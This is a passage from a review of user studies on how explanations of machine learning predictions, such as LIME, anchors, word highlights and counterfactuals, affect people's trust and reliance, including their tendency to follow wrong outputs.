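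Suppose 80 of 100 predictions are trustworthy. A suspicious user who trusts only 20, all of them trustworthy, has 100% precision but 25% recall. A credulous user who trusts all 100 has 80% precision and 100% recall. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 40% for the suspicious user and 89% for the credulous one.

The table below gives the range of average F1 scores across four types of classifier. "Parzen" is the method that approximates the classifier across all inputs, and "random" lists ten features at random.

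| Explanation method | F1, book reviews | F1, DVD reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.6–14.8% | 14.2–14.5% |
| Greedy | 45.0–53.7% | 46.6–58.1% |
| Parzen | 84.0–94.3% | 81.7–94.2% |
| LIME | 94.5–96.7% | 91.8–96.6% |

LIME did best with every classifier on both datasets. With the weaker methods, the simulated user either distrusted predictions it should have trusted (low recall) or trusted too many (low precision). Poor explanations can therefore cause both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust, at least in a user who accepts them without question.

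However, the size of the gaps depends partly on how the researchers programmed the simulated user. Greedy and random explanations don't include weights, so the user distrusted a prediction if even one untrustworthy feature appeared in the list. When a quarter of all features are untrustworthy, a random list of ten has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. The user would then distrust almost every prediction, whereas a person might ignore one odd word in ten. The F1 score also gives only a small penalty for trusting too much, as the example shows. The paper doesn't report what share of predictions were trustworthy, so it is unclear how much better LIME did than simply trusting every prediction.

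The second simulation tested whether explanations could help a user choose the better of two models. The researchers added ten artificial features that were linked to the correct answer in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5. The simulated user looked at a limited number of explanations, marked any artificial features in them as untrustworthy and chose the model with fewer untrustworthy predictions. Across 800 runs, it chose the better model most often with LIME explanations picked by SP-LIME, especially when it saw only a few explanations. With Parzen explanations, it did only slightly better than chance.

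Both simulated users recognised every bad feature they were shown and reasoned about it without mistakes. The simulations therefore show that LIME's explanations contain information an ideal user could use to decide what to trust, but not how often a real person would notice that information.

### Claims that the 2016 paper did not test on people

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that faithful, intelligible explanations help people trust and use machine learning effectively. They also argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight. Both claims are plausible, but the paper presents them as reasons for LIME's design, not as experimental findings.

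None of the experiments tested whether changing the completeness or complexity of explanations changes people's trust. Explanations had up to six words in the choice between classifiers and ten in the word-removal task, but the tasks were different, so comparing their results wouldn't show how length affects trust. Nobody saw an explanation with hundreds of features. In the Data Skeptic interview, Ribeiro says that users who want a very precise explanation must take the time to read a long one, but this doesn't imply that a long explanation makes people distrust the model.

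The comparison between LIME and the greedy method comes closest to testing how explanation quality affects people. Crowd workers chose the better classifier less often with the greedy method's explanations than with LIME's, but the experiment measured their choices, not their trust. Later researchers deliberately made explanations worse and measured trust directly.

The paper also says that an explanation can increase trust in a model that has just made a mistake. Its example is a picture of a Labrador that appears to play an acoustic guitar. Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 32%, "acoustic guitar" 24% and "Labrador" 21%. LIME showed that the network predicted "electric guitar" because of the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. Ribeiro says in the interview that he still trusts the model because it is "doing sensible things".

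This trust is based on the explanation alone, since the record in this case is one wrong answer. It may be reasonable, because a model that confuses two kinds of guitar is probably safer to use than one that guesses from the background. But the paper offers only its authors' own reaction to one picture as evidence. As background, it cites earlier findings that explanations can increase acceptance of film recommendations and other automated systems, but people can accept more recommendations even when the recommendations don't deserve it.

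### Anchors and the limits of an explanation

Two years later, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) tested in *Anchors* whether people can tell where an explanation applies. They compared LIME with anchors, the if-then rules described earlier.

The participants were 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. They tried to predict the outputs of a model that predicts people's incomes, a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be arrested again, and a system that answers questions about images. For the first two models, they browsed ten predictions without explanations and then predicted the model's output on ten new cases. They made predictions again after seeing one explanation and after seeing two. Each student saw LIME explanations for one of these two models and anchor explanations for the other.

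Students were told to answer only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". The table gives the share of cases they answered, then the share of those answers that were right.

| Explanations seen | Income | Rearrest | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80%, 55% right | 64%, 83% right | 40%, 62% right | 31%, 68% right |
| One from LIME | 89%, 68% right | 55%, 98% right | 72%, 58% right | 54%, 76% right |
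| One anchor | 43%, 100% right | 25%, 98% right | 32%, 93% right | 27%, 99% right |
| Two from LIME | 79%, 90% right | 63%, 73% right | not tested | not tested |
| Two anchors | 62%, 87% right | 45%, 96% right | not tested | not tested |

The danger was clearest with the first image, where students answered far more questions after one LIME explanation but got a slightly smaller share of them right. They gave confident wrong answers to roughly 30% of all questions, compared with 15% when they had no explanation and 2% with an anchor. More explanation did not always help. On the rearrest model, a second LIME explanation coincided with a fall in correct answers from 98% to 73%, below the level without any explanation.

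Anchors did well partly because students with anchors answered less often. On the income model, students with one anchor answered 43% of cases and got all of them right. Students with one LIME explanation got about 61% of all cases right but were confidently wrong on about 28%. Which is preferable depends on the harm a confident mistake would do, which is high for a doctor and low for someone choosing a film.

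Students were also faster with anchors. On the income model, they took 13 seconds per prediction after seeing one anchor, compared with 28.5 seconds after one LIME explanation. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors, and many said that applying a rule was easier than combining weights. Two students thought they would be more precise with LIME, but both were more precise with anchors.

Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated users on three datasets, and the results help explain the difference. A simulated user who applied LIME's weights to every new case predicted the model's output correctly 66% to 81% of the time, compared with 93% to nearly 100% for anchors. The researchers then let the LIME user answer only above a confidence threshold, which they tuned on the test data to match the anchors' precision, something no real user could have done. With that threshold, neither method consistently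 covered more cases.

Anchors can also be too narrow to be useful. The income model gave one man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and country. The anchor was accurate but would apply to few other people, and the researchers acknowledge that a LIME explanation might be more informative in such a case.

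Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, retested both methods without the "I don't know" option, so participants had to predict the model's output in every case. The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. The model was wrong in half of the cases, so nobody could do well just by giving the true answer. With income data, LIME raised participants' accuracy by 11 percentage points and anchors raised it by 5, though the gain from anchors could have been chance. With film reviews, neither method had a clear effect. The margins of error were around 9 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the results suggest that anchors helped people in 2018 mainly by letting them recognise when they didn't know what the model would do.

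Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the model had reached its output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation higher were better at predicting what the model would do when the input changed. People's trust in an explanation may therefore be a poor guide to how well they understand the model, even when they have just studied the explanation and tried to use it.

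## How inaccurate explanations affect trust in accurate and inaccurate systems

If people are poor judges of explanations, an unsound explanation might not reduce their trust in a system, and might even raise it. To test this, researchers have to make the explanations worse while keeping the system's outputs the same. Papenmeier and colleagues did this in 2019 with three systems of very different accuracy, so their results also show how the effect of bad explanations compares with the effect of low accuracy.

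### Random highlights in a tweet filter

Participants played the administrator of a company's social media pages and had to pick out offensive tweets. Of the 327 participants, 286 gave valid answers. Each person first sorted 15 tweets alone. They then received 15 "very similar" tweets, which were actually the same ones, along with a classifier's verdict on each. Afterwards they answered a 19-item questionnaire about their trust in the system.

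The best classifier, a neural network, classified 97% of test tweets correctly. The middle one was a simpler model whose accuracy the researchers reduced to 76% by setting every word's weight to +1 or −1. The worst, at 3% accuracy, was the same neural network trained on reversed labels, so it classified almost every offensive tweet as harmless and vice versa.

Each explanation highlighted four words in a tweet. Sound explanations highlighted the words that had most influenced the classifier, and unsound ones highlighted words at random. Other participants saw the classifier's verdicts without highlights. About 32 people saw each of the nine combinations of classifier and explanation.

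To check whether the highlights were sound, the researchers gave each classifier only the highlighted words. It gave its original classification at least 97% of the time with sound highlights and 72% to 77% of the time with random ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The random highlights were therefore somewhat informative, since four words out of about fifteen will sometimes include the one that matters for the classification.

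The table shows average reported trust, where a higher number means more trust.

| Classifier's accuracy | Sound highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust the most. Whichever highlights they saw, people trusted the classifier that was 97% accurate more than the 76% one, and the 76% one more than the 3% one. Highlights never raised reported trust. With the 97% classifier, sound and random highlights lowered it by the same amount, and with the 3% classifier neither made a clear difference. The soundness of the highlights made a difference only with the 76% classifier, where random highlights lowered trust by 0.4 points and sound highlights did not lower it.

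However, accuracy affected trust more than explanations did partly because one classifier was too inaccurate for anyone to deploy. Among people who saw no highlights, trust was 0.4 points lower with the 76% classifier than with the 97% one. Adding random highlights to the 76% classifier lowered trust by another 0.4 points. Within a realistic range of accuracy, a nonsensical explanation may therefore reduce trust as much as a fairly large drop in accuracy, although the comparison is rough because each group had only 32 people.

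Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that the 76% classifier's three or four mistakes in 15 tweets made people pay more attention to how it worked. Sound highlights, unlike random ones, could then give some hint of why it had gone wrong. Another possible reason is that the random highlights were worse for this classifier. On the tweets participants saw, random highlights reproduced the verdict 64% of the time for the 76% classifier, compared with 74% for the other two.

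People's ratings of how well they understood the system followed a similar pattern. With the 76% classifier, random highlights lowered these ratings from 3.7 to 2.9 out of 5, while sound highlights left them almost unchanged. With the 97% classifier, people who saw no highlights felt they understood the system best. They had not been shown how it worked, so they probably felt this way because they agreed with its classifications.

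Participants also rated the 3% classifier as much less predictable than the 97% one, although the two were equally predictable because they always gave opposite verdicts. Anyone who noticed this could have reversed the 3% classifier's verdicts and been right almost every time, but accurate highlights don't seem to have helped people notice.

### Following the classifier into error

The trust participants reported did not match their behaviour. Because participants had already sorted the same tweets, the researchers could see when someone changed a correct answer to the classifier's wrong one. The table shows how often this happened, as a share of the times it could have.

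| Classifier's accuracy | Sound highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 36% | 17% | 6% |
| 76% | 12% | 13% | 11% |
| 3% | 7% | 7% | 9% |

People who saw the 97% accurate classifier without highlights reported the most trust in it but rarely followed its wrong predictions. Those who saw it with accurate highlights reported less trust, yet followed its wrong predictions six times as often.

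The difference was statistically significant, but it rests on very few decisions. A classifier with 97% accuracy makes about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each participant had roughly one chance to follow a wrong prediction. With 32 people in a group, 36% is about eleven people and 6% is about two. The study also used ten different sets of tweets, and some of the mistakes may have been more believable than others. Papenmeier and colleagues describe the behavioural results as ambiguous and say the measure needs validation.

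Sound highlights may have made people more willing to follow the 97% classifier whether it was right or wrong. When a participant's first answer was wrong and the classifier's was right, people switched 32% of the time with sound highlights, 26% with none and 19% with random ones. Random highlights therefore seem to have made people less likely to accept the classifier's correct answers, even though people reported the same trust as with sound highlights.

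With the 76% classifier, random highlights had one useful effect. When participants had made the same mistake as the classifier, those shown random highlights changed to the correct answer 19% of the time, compared with 9% for those shown sound highlights and 5% for those shown none. The random highlights apparently made them doubt a classification they had agreed with. But they were also slightly more likely to abandon correct answers that matched the classifier's, so the highlights did not simply improve their judgment.

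### Explanations that make no sense and explanations that are untrue

Random highlights are unsound, but they also look odd. A reader who sees "the" and "on" highlighted in an insulting tweet needs no knowledge of the classifier to find this strange. Papenmeier's experiment therefore can't show whether people reacted to unsoundness or to implausibility. (Kulesza and his co-authors lowered soundness in a less obvious way, by simplifying the system's reasoning.)

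In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System Accuracy*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs with labels that supposedly came from a classifier. For some students 95% of the labels were right, and for others 70%. Some students also saw boxes around telling features such as eyes, ears and snouts, others saw boxes around the background or a patch of fur, and the rest saw no boxes. The researchers drew the boxes by hand and there was no real classifier, so the explanations differed in how sensible they looked but not in how accurately they described a classifier's reasoning.

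The students then looked at 50 new photographs and guessed whether the classifier would label each one correctly. Finally, they estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Students who had seen senseless boxes expected significantly more mistakes than the other students did. They also gave significantly lower percentage estimates than students who had seen no boxes. They underestimated the classifier's accuracy even though they had seen how often its labels were right, since anyone can tell a cat from a dog. Students who had seen sensible boxes gave similar estimates to those who had seen none.

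It may be reasonable to expect more mistakes on new photographs. A classifier that recognises dogs by the grass behind them may fail on a dog indoors, and the same inference counted as a success in the husky experiment. The low percentage estimates are harder to defend if the students thought the question was about the labels they had already seen.

The experiment by Nourani and her co-authors does not establish their claim that understanding a system's logic matters more for trust than its record of results. They analysed how far each estimate of the system's accuracy was from the true figure, which removes much of the effect that accuracy itself had on the estimates. They also measured perceived accuracy and inferred its effect on trust from earlier research.

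Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, tested untrue explanations from a real system that answered yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as whether someone had cut an orange on a plate. The system explained an answer by marking the relevant parts of the video and showing how strongly it had detected the action, the object and the location. The researchers created untrue explanations by pairing answers with explanations from other questions.

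In one experiment, 160 online workers were divided into four groups. One had no AI help, one saw only the system's answers, one saw the answers with true explanations, and one saw them with untrue explanations. Everyone answered 20 questions and learned the correct answer after each one. The system answered 16 of the 20 correctly.

Workers who saw true explanations made the fewest errors. Those who saw untrue explanations made significantly more errors than workers who saw only the system's answers, and more than workers with no AI help. Workers who saw only the answers agreed with the system about 80% of the time. Those who saw true explanations agreed more often, and those who saw untrue explanations agreed least often.

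The researchers conclude that untrue explanations made people mistrust the system and quickly reject its answers. But the explanations sent people to the wrong part of the video, so a simpler possibility is that workers saw no orange there and answered "no", whatever they thought of the system. This would also explain why workers with untrue explanations were faster than those with no explanations.

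Estimates of the system's accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers had expected untrue explanations to lower these estimates, as senseless boxes had in the cat and dog experiment. Untrue explanations clearly harmed people's decisions, but there is little evidence here that they harmed trust in the system's accuracy.

### Expectation mismatch

Papenmeier and colleagues attribute their questionnaire results to expectation mismatch, an idea they take from a 2008 study by Glass and others. A person reading a tweet forms a view of whether it is offensive and which words make it so. The person trusts the classifier less if its decision conflicts with that view or if it highlights different words.

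The 97% classifier without highlights produced almost no conflicts and earned the most trust. Adding sound highlights could create conflicts, because the classifier relies on statistical associations and may pick words that a person would not. The 76% classifier with random highlights produced wrong verdicts and strange reasons. The 3% classifier produced so many wrong verdicts that trust may already have been too low for strange highlights to reduce it much further.

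This account fits the questionnaire results, but Papenmeier and colleagues did not measure what people expected. It also doesn't explain why people with sound highlights accepted the 97%-accurate classifier's mistakes more often than people without highlights.

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) measured mismatch directly in an experiment they ran in 2022. They asked 218 people to rate, from 0% to 100%, how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score that supposedly came from an algorithm. Three of the scores were accurate, according to an earlier assessment by six graduate students in organisational psychology. The other three were 40% too low.

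After each applicant, participants said how far they agreed that the algorithm had returned the value they expected. They also said how much they trusted the algorithm. The researchers then tested whether mismatch was a mediator, meaning a step through which inaccurate scores reduced trust:

1. Inaccurate scores raised mismatch by 0.62 points on a five-point scale, from 2.74 to 3.36.
2. Each additional point of mismatch went with 0.72 points less trust.
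3. Multiplying these figures gives a loss of about 0.45 points of trust through mismatch.
4. The total loss of trust from inaccurate scores was 0.44 points, so mismatch accounted for all of it.

Mismatch explained less of people's behaviour. On average, participants' own ratings were 14.7 points away from the accurate scores and 26.9 points from the inaccurate ones. Mismatch accounted for 5.3 points of this 12.3-point difference. Part of the rest may arise because anyone who rates an applicant from the CV alone will end up further from a score that is much too low.

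Hunsicker and his co-authors also suspect that anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, kept people from moving further from the inaccurate scores. They note that people's behaviour need not match their trust, citing Papenmeier's 2022 follow-up, *It's Complicated*.

These results support expectation mismatch as a mechanism but don't prove it. The researchers varied the accuracy of the scores, not mismatch itself, and participants reported mismatch and trust at almost the same moment. People who already distrusted the algorithm might therefore have been more likely to call its score unexpected. The researchers also originally planned to test perceived competence as the mediator, and chose mismatch only after preregistering the study.

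### When an explanation fails to reveal a mistake

Half of Hunsicker's participants also saw a bar chart of how five features had affected each score: work experience, type of education, final grade, Microsoft Office skills and English. When a score was too low, the bars were too low as well. For example, the chart showed one applicant's above-average grade and fluent English as counting against them. The researchers expected participants to compare the chart with the CV, notice the conflict and reject the score.

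The charts did not increase mismatch, and they left reported trust almost unchanged. But they made people feel that they understood the algorithm better, with ratings rising from 2.58 to 3.04. People who saw the charts also stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't, although the effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis. The charts made no clear difference when the scores were accurate.

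The chart matched the score but not the CV, so people who compared it with the CV had good evidence of a mistake. Those who compared it only with the score had an apparent reason to accept the score. Users can therefore notice a mismatch only if they check an explanation against something other than the output it explains.

A mismatch with a user's expectations also doesn't show whether the user or the system is wrong. Hunsicker and colleagues point out that an AI system could be right when it contradicts what a user expects. They cite an experiment by Kizilcec in which students who received lower grades than they expected trusted the grading system less. Users who lose trust whenever a system surprises them will reject it most often when they could have learned something from it.

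### Tasks that users cannot check

*Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) used tasks that gave people almost no basis of their own for judging the system, unlike the tasks with tweets, cats and dogs. Its 162 participants predicted whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day somewhere in Australia, or whether a water source was safe to drink. Each did eight tasks with help from a system called SAL3. They didn't know that SAL3 chose its answers at random, or that the researchers had picked the cases so that exactly half of its answers were wrong.

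There were no real reasons for SAL3's predictions, so the researchers wrote a program to find a justification for each one. According to one explanation, a woman was at low risk of stroke because 86.36% of people with similar values for the "most influential features" were also at low risk. The percentage was correct, but the explanation omitted how many people it covered, and no feature had influenced the prediction. Other explanations listed values that, if different, would supposedly have changed the prediction.

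Participants made their own prediction, saw SAL3's, and then chose whether to change their answer. Some also saw explanations. When SAL3 disagreed with them, the odds of switching to its answer were 2.18 times as high with an explanation. That would raise a 50% chance of switching to about 69%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.04 to 4.56, so the true effect could be very small or very large.

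Explanations also raised participants' confidence in their final answers and their reported trust in SAL3, even though SAL3 was no more accurate than a coin toss. The odds of giving a higher trust rating were 2.68 times as high with explanations as without them. Explanations made participants more willing to let SAL3 label the remaining cases alone.

People who were unsure of their first answer switched much more often. Without explanations, people with no confidence switched about 71% of the time and fully confident people about 10%. With explanations, these figures were 87% and 14%. Sadeghi and colleagues had predicted that explanations would affect unsure people more, but found no significant evidence for this.

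SAL3's agreement with a participant's first answer raised the odds of reporting higher final confidence almost tenfold, while its explanations roughly doubled them. Participants had no way of knowing that SAL3 was guessing, so they couldn't tell that its agreement was no evidence that they were right. When people can't check an answer, they can come to trust a system without good reason because it matches their expectations, just as easily as they can lose justified trust in one that doesn't.

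Sadeghi and her co-authors argue that studies of explanations and trust disagree partly because some tasks are easier to check than others. If users can easily see whether an output is right, they judge the system by its results and may ignore the explanations. If they can't, a persuasive explanation helps them decide. Their argument fits the SAL3 results but not all the earlier ones. Senseless boxes lowered students' estimates of the classifier's accuracy even though the students could check every cat and dog label at a glance.

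Plausibility probably matters too. Random highlights and boxes around grass look wrong to almost anyone, while a statistic about similar patients looks like a good reason, and so can a language model's fluent but unsound explanation. SAL3's explanations were both plausible and hard to check, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It also had no group with sound explanations, so it doesn't show that misleading explanations raise trust more than honest ones. For SAL3, though, the honest explanation would have been that the system had guessed.

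### Does accuracy or explanation matter more?

*Effect of AI Explanations on Human Perceptions of Patient-Facing AI-Powered Healthcare Systems* (Zhang, Genc and colleagues, 2021) presents a much larger experiment, in which 3,423 online workers used an AI tool to decide whether a radiology report described a normal or abnormal finding. The researchers varied whether the model was good or weak and how fully the tool explained its predictions.

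Information about the model's performance could increase trust and make the tool seem more useful. Explanations of individual predictions made the tool easier to understand but did not necessarily increase trust. When the model was weak, people trusted it less the more information they received, as they should if the information was sound. The effect of explanations also depended on whether the person agreed with the prediction and whether it was correct. We would expect agreement to matter if mismatch drives trust.

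de Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *AI Trust*, compared accuracy and explanation on the same trust scale. They recruited 215 people, of whom they analysed 211, to play a game in which they decided whether to eat or avoid mushrooms. A model gave a recommendation for each mushroom, and players then learned whether they had decided well. Everyone played two rounds of 12 mushrooms, one with a model that was 96% accurate and one with a model that was 60% accurate. The researchers had made the weaker model by reversing 30% of the labels in its training data.

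Some players saw LIME explanations. Others saw counterfactual explanations, which showed what would have to change for the model to recommend the opposite. The rest saw none.

On a trust scale from 0 to 7, players gave the 96% model 5.34 and the 60% model 4.05, a difference of about 1.3 points. Average trust was 4.98 with LIME, 4.60 with counterfactuals and 4.50 without explanations. LIME raised trust by about 0.5 points compared with no explanations, but the small difference between counterfactuals and no explanations could have been chance. When players answered a single direct question about their trust, the type of explanation had no significant effect.

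The researchers also report effect sizes, which estimate the share of variation in trust that each factor explains after setting aside the other factors. These were 46% for accuracy and 3.3% for explanation, but they exaggerate the gap. Each player rated both models, so the figure for accuracy excludes stable differences between trusting and suspicious people. The figure for explanation includes those differences because each player saw only one type of explanation. The raw differences of 1.3 points for accuracy and 0.5 points for explanation are easier to compare, and they still favour accuracy. However, both depend on the study's design. If the two models had been closer in accuracy, accuracy would probably have looked less important.

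The game also varied risk. In the high-risk version, a second poisonous mushroom killed the player's character, whereas in the low-risk version players only fell ill after eating three. Higher stakes lowered trust in the 60% model from 4.41 to 3.68 but made no significant difference to trust in the 96% model. Players were also less willing to let the 60% model decide for them when the stakes were high, but risk had no significant effect on how often they followed its recommendations.

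LIME raised reported trust in both models by a similar amount, so the researchers warned that explanations can create trust in an unreliable system and lead to overreliance. But how often players followed the recommendations (see the table) suggests otherwise.

| Model's accuracy | LIME | Counterfactuals | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 93% | 84% | 84% |
| 60% | 75% | 81% | 84% |

Without explanations, players followed the good and poor models equally often, even though they said they trusted the poor one less. With LIME, they followed the good model more and the poor model less. LIME therefore seems to have made players more selective in practice, although their questionnaire answers alone would have suggested that it made them trust the poor model too much. The researchers did not report separately how often players followed right and wrong recommendations, so players may have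 rejected some correct advice from the poor model.

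## Incomplete and oversimplified explanations

Many designers shorten explanations to make them easier to read. An explanation is incomplete if it leaves things out, and unsound if it describes a simpler process than the real one. In a 2013 experiment with a music recommender, Kulesza and colleagues varied soundness and completeness separately, and the two seemed to affect trust differently.

### A music recommender explained in four ways

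The 17 participants were 19 to 34 years old and had no background in computer science. Each named five artists for a playlist. The recommender searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose listening best matched this list, and used their habits to choose 20 artists. A set of 100 decision trees then voted on popular songs by those artists. (A decision tree sorts items by testing their features one after another. Here the features included tempo, loudness and "danceability".) The playlist consisted of the songs with the most votes, up to a maximum of eight.

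Participants listened to the playlist with paper explanations in front of them. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the recommender had chosen it.

One sheet explained the choice of song, and its soundness varied. The soundest version showed a sample of the 100 trees. For the medium version, the researchers trained a single tree to imitate the votes of all 100. For the least sound version, they trained a "stump", a tree that tests only one feature. A participant might therefore read, wrongly, that the recommender had picked a song for its danceability without using its tempo, loudness or other features. Kulesza and his co-authors compare this to a film site explaining its recommendations by genre.

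How complete an explanation was depended on what other information participants received. They saw 5, 10 or 15 of the similar listeners and the artists those people played. Some also saw how certain the recommender was about each song, and some saw a flow chart of the whole process. Everyone had a full list of the features the recommender could use.

| Explanations | Choice of song | Similar listeners | Certainty | Overview | Participants |
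|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Medium on both | One tree | 10 | Yes | No | 5 |
| Sound but incomplete | Sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No | 4 |
| Complete but unsound | One-feature stump | 15 | Yes | Yes | 4 |

The researchers scored understanding from 0 to 10 by counting participants' correct statements about the recommender and subtracting the incorrect ones. People with sound and complete explanations had three of the four highest scores, and only they could correctly describe how the recommender chose songs. The group with sound but incomplete explanations saw the same trees as they did, but its scores were among the worst. The group with complete but unsound explanations had the second-highest average score and best understood how the recommender chose artists.

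Sounder explanations also left people with more questions. Participants who saw the sample of 100 trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail an average of 7.0 times each, compared with 3.3 times for the others.

The researchers compared the explanations' perceived benefits with the mental demand, effort and frustration they involved, to see whether they seemed worthwhile. The complete but unsound explanations had the best balance, more than three times as favourable as the medium explanations or the sound but incomplete ones. The sound and complete explanations also did well.

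The pattern was different for trust. The researchers measured it by asking participants to rate, on 21-point scales, whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included all the important information, then adding the two ratings. Trust was highest among participants given sound and complete explanations. The three lowest scores all came from people given complete but unsound explanations, while those given sound but incomplete ones trusted them more.

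These scores measure trust in an explanation, not trust in the recommender's accuracy. The group with the least trust had the second-best understanding, so people can learn from explanations they don't believe. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out the reverse case, in which an explanation makes people trust an AI system more although they don't understand how it works. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research from the social sciences, sums up the music experiment as showing that completeness matters more than soundness, which fits the results for understanding and effort but not for trust.

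### Leaving things out and saying untrue things

Participants who had the most information about the process but an untrue account of why the recommender chose each song trusted their explanations least. The group that saw only five similar listeners and no overview trusted its explanations more, even though they omitted more. The loss of trust therefore seems to come from simplifying the explanation until it was false. Omission may also have reduced trust, but by less, since participants trusted the sound explanations more when they were also complete.

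Participants barely distinguished inaccuracy from incompleteness. Their ratings of accuracy and completeness differed by only 1.5 points on average, so people who saw the stump judged their explanations incomplete as well as inaccurate. Kulesza and his co-authors regard the judgment of incompleteness as a mistake, because this group had received the fullest set of sheets. But a stump does leave out most of the features. One participant asked why the explanation kept returning to loudness and never mentioned energy "or like, anything else". Reducing a model to one feature makes the explanation both inaccurate and incomplete, so the experiment can't fully separate the two.

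The stump's sheet also marked the other features as unused. LIME caps the number of features it shows and leaves out the rest without marking them as irrelevant, although a reader may well assume that they are.

People are also poor at telling when an explanation is complete. Every participant assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice. After reading the full list of features several times, one participant asked whether the recommender considered lyrics.

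The study is weak evidence because each group had only four or five people, so one unusual person could shift a group's average considerably. The researchers describe the study as qualitative. If the type of explanation had made no difference, the three lowest trust scores would still all have come from the same group about 3% of the time, and at least three of the four highest understanding scores would have come from the same group about 12% of the time. Even these figures make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the researchers examined many outcomes and the most striking patterns are the ones people notice afterwards.

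A much larger study of language models had similar results. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 people one moral scenario each, with an image, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. They left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

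| Reasoning | Reported an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 16% | 3.23 |
| Step removed | 39% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction added | 69% | 2.33 |
| Detail invented | 66% | 2.22 |

Removing a step lowered trust by 0.37 points, well under half the loss from a contradiction or an invented detail. Much of the difference is probably because fewer people noticed the omission. Across all the flawed reasoning, people who reported an error rated their trust at 1.99 on average, while those who missed it rated theirs at 3.12, almost as high as for intact reasoning. But people who already distrusted the system may also have been more likely to report an error.

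When an explanation left out a step, people overlooked the omission and still strongly agreed with the verdict or trusted the system in 27.5% of cases, about twice the share for the other errors. Omissions were also the most common error in unedited reasoning from six models.

Having another model check the reasoning helps only partly. With a general prompt, AI checkers caught 31% of the omissions. When prompted to look specifically for omissions, they caught 90% but also flagged half of the intact reasoning.

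The comparison with the music experiment is loose. A contradiction or an invented detail makes an argument worse, but Park and colleagues did not test whether any of the reasoning described how the model had actually reached its verdict. They also asked about errors before trust, which may have made readers more critical than usual. Some readers may have filled in a missing step because it seemed too obvious to mention. Their continued trust would be reasonable if they filled it in correctly.

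### Alternatives the user already has in mind

A well-chosen omission can even increase trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" contains six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent prefers free coffee to shop coffee. If the question is why it didn't borrow someone else's card, two reasons are enough: its own card was available, and it prefers to use its own.

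Winikoff compared full answers with shorter, contrastive ones, using a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed responses from 104 people, some of whom saw no explanations. The shorter answers left out true reasons but added nothing false. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with the shorter answers and 3.0 with the full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

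In one scenario, however, most participants preferred the full answer to the shorter one. The shorter answer explained why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants had not been thinking about tossing, so the explanation answered a question they hadn't asked. Whether an omission is harmful may therefore depend on the alternative the user has in mind.

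Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion about medical chatbots in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker Apps*. They showed 750 healthy people in the UK a three-minute video in which a chatbot asked about symptoms and then diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of arteries in the head. The diagnosis came with one of three explanations or with no explanation.

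| Explanation | For migraine | For temporal arteritis |
|---|---|---|
| Main symptoms | Headache that came on slowly, nausea | Severe pain at the temples, painful scalp and jaw |
| Similar cases | 8,217 people with these symptoms had migraine | 8,217 people with these symptoms had temporal arteritis |
| Counterfactual | Without nausea, the chatbot would have suggested a tension headache | Without scalp and jaw pain, it would have suggested migraine |

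Participants answered questions about their trust in the explanation, including their faith in it and understanding of it. The type of explanation made no significant difference. For migraine, differences as large as those observed would arise by chance 65% of the time (P = 0.65). For temporal arteritis the figure was 9%, which the researchers call marginally significant, although it is above the usual 5% threshold. People who saw no explanation did not trust the chatbot's account significantly less than those who saw one. Woodcock and her co-authors suggest that the conversation itself already worked as an explanation.

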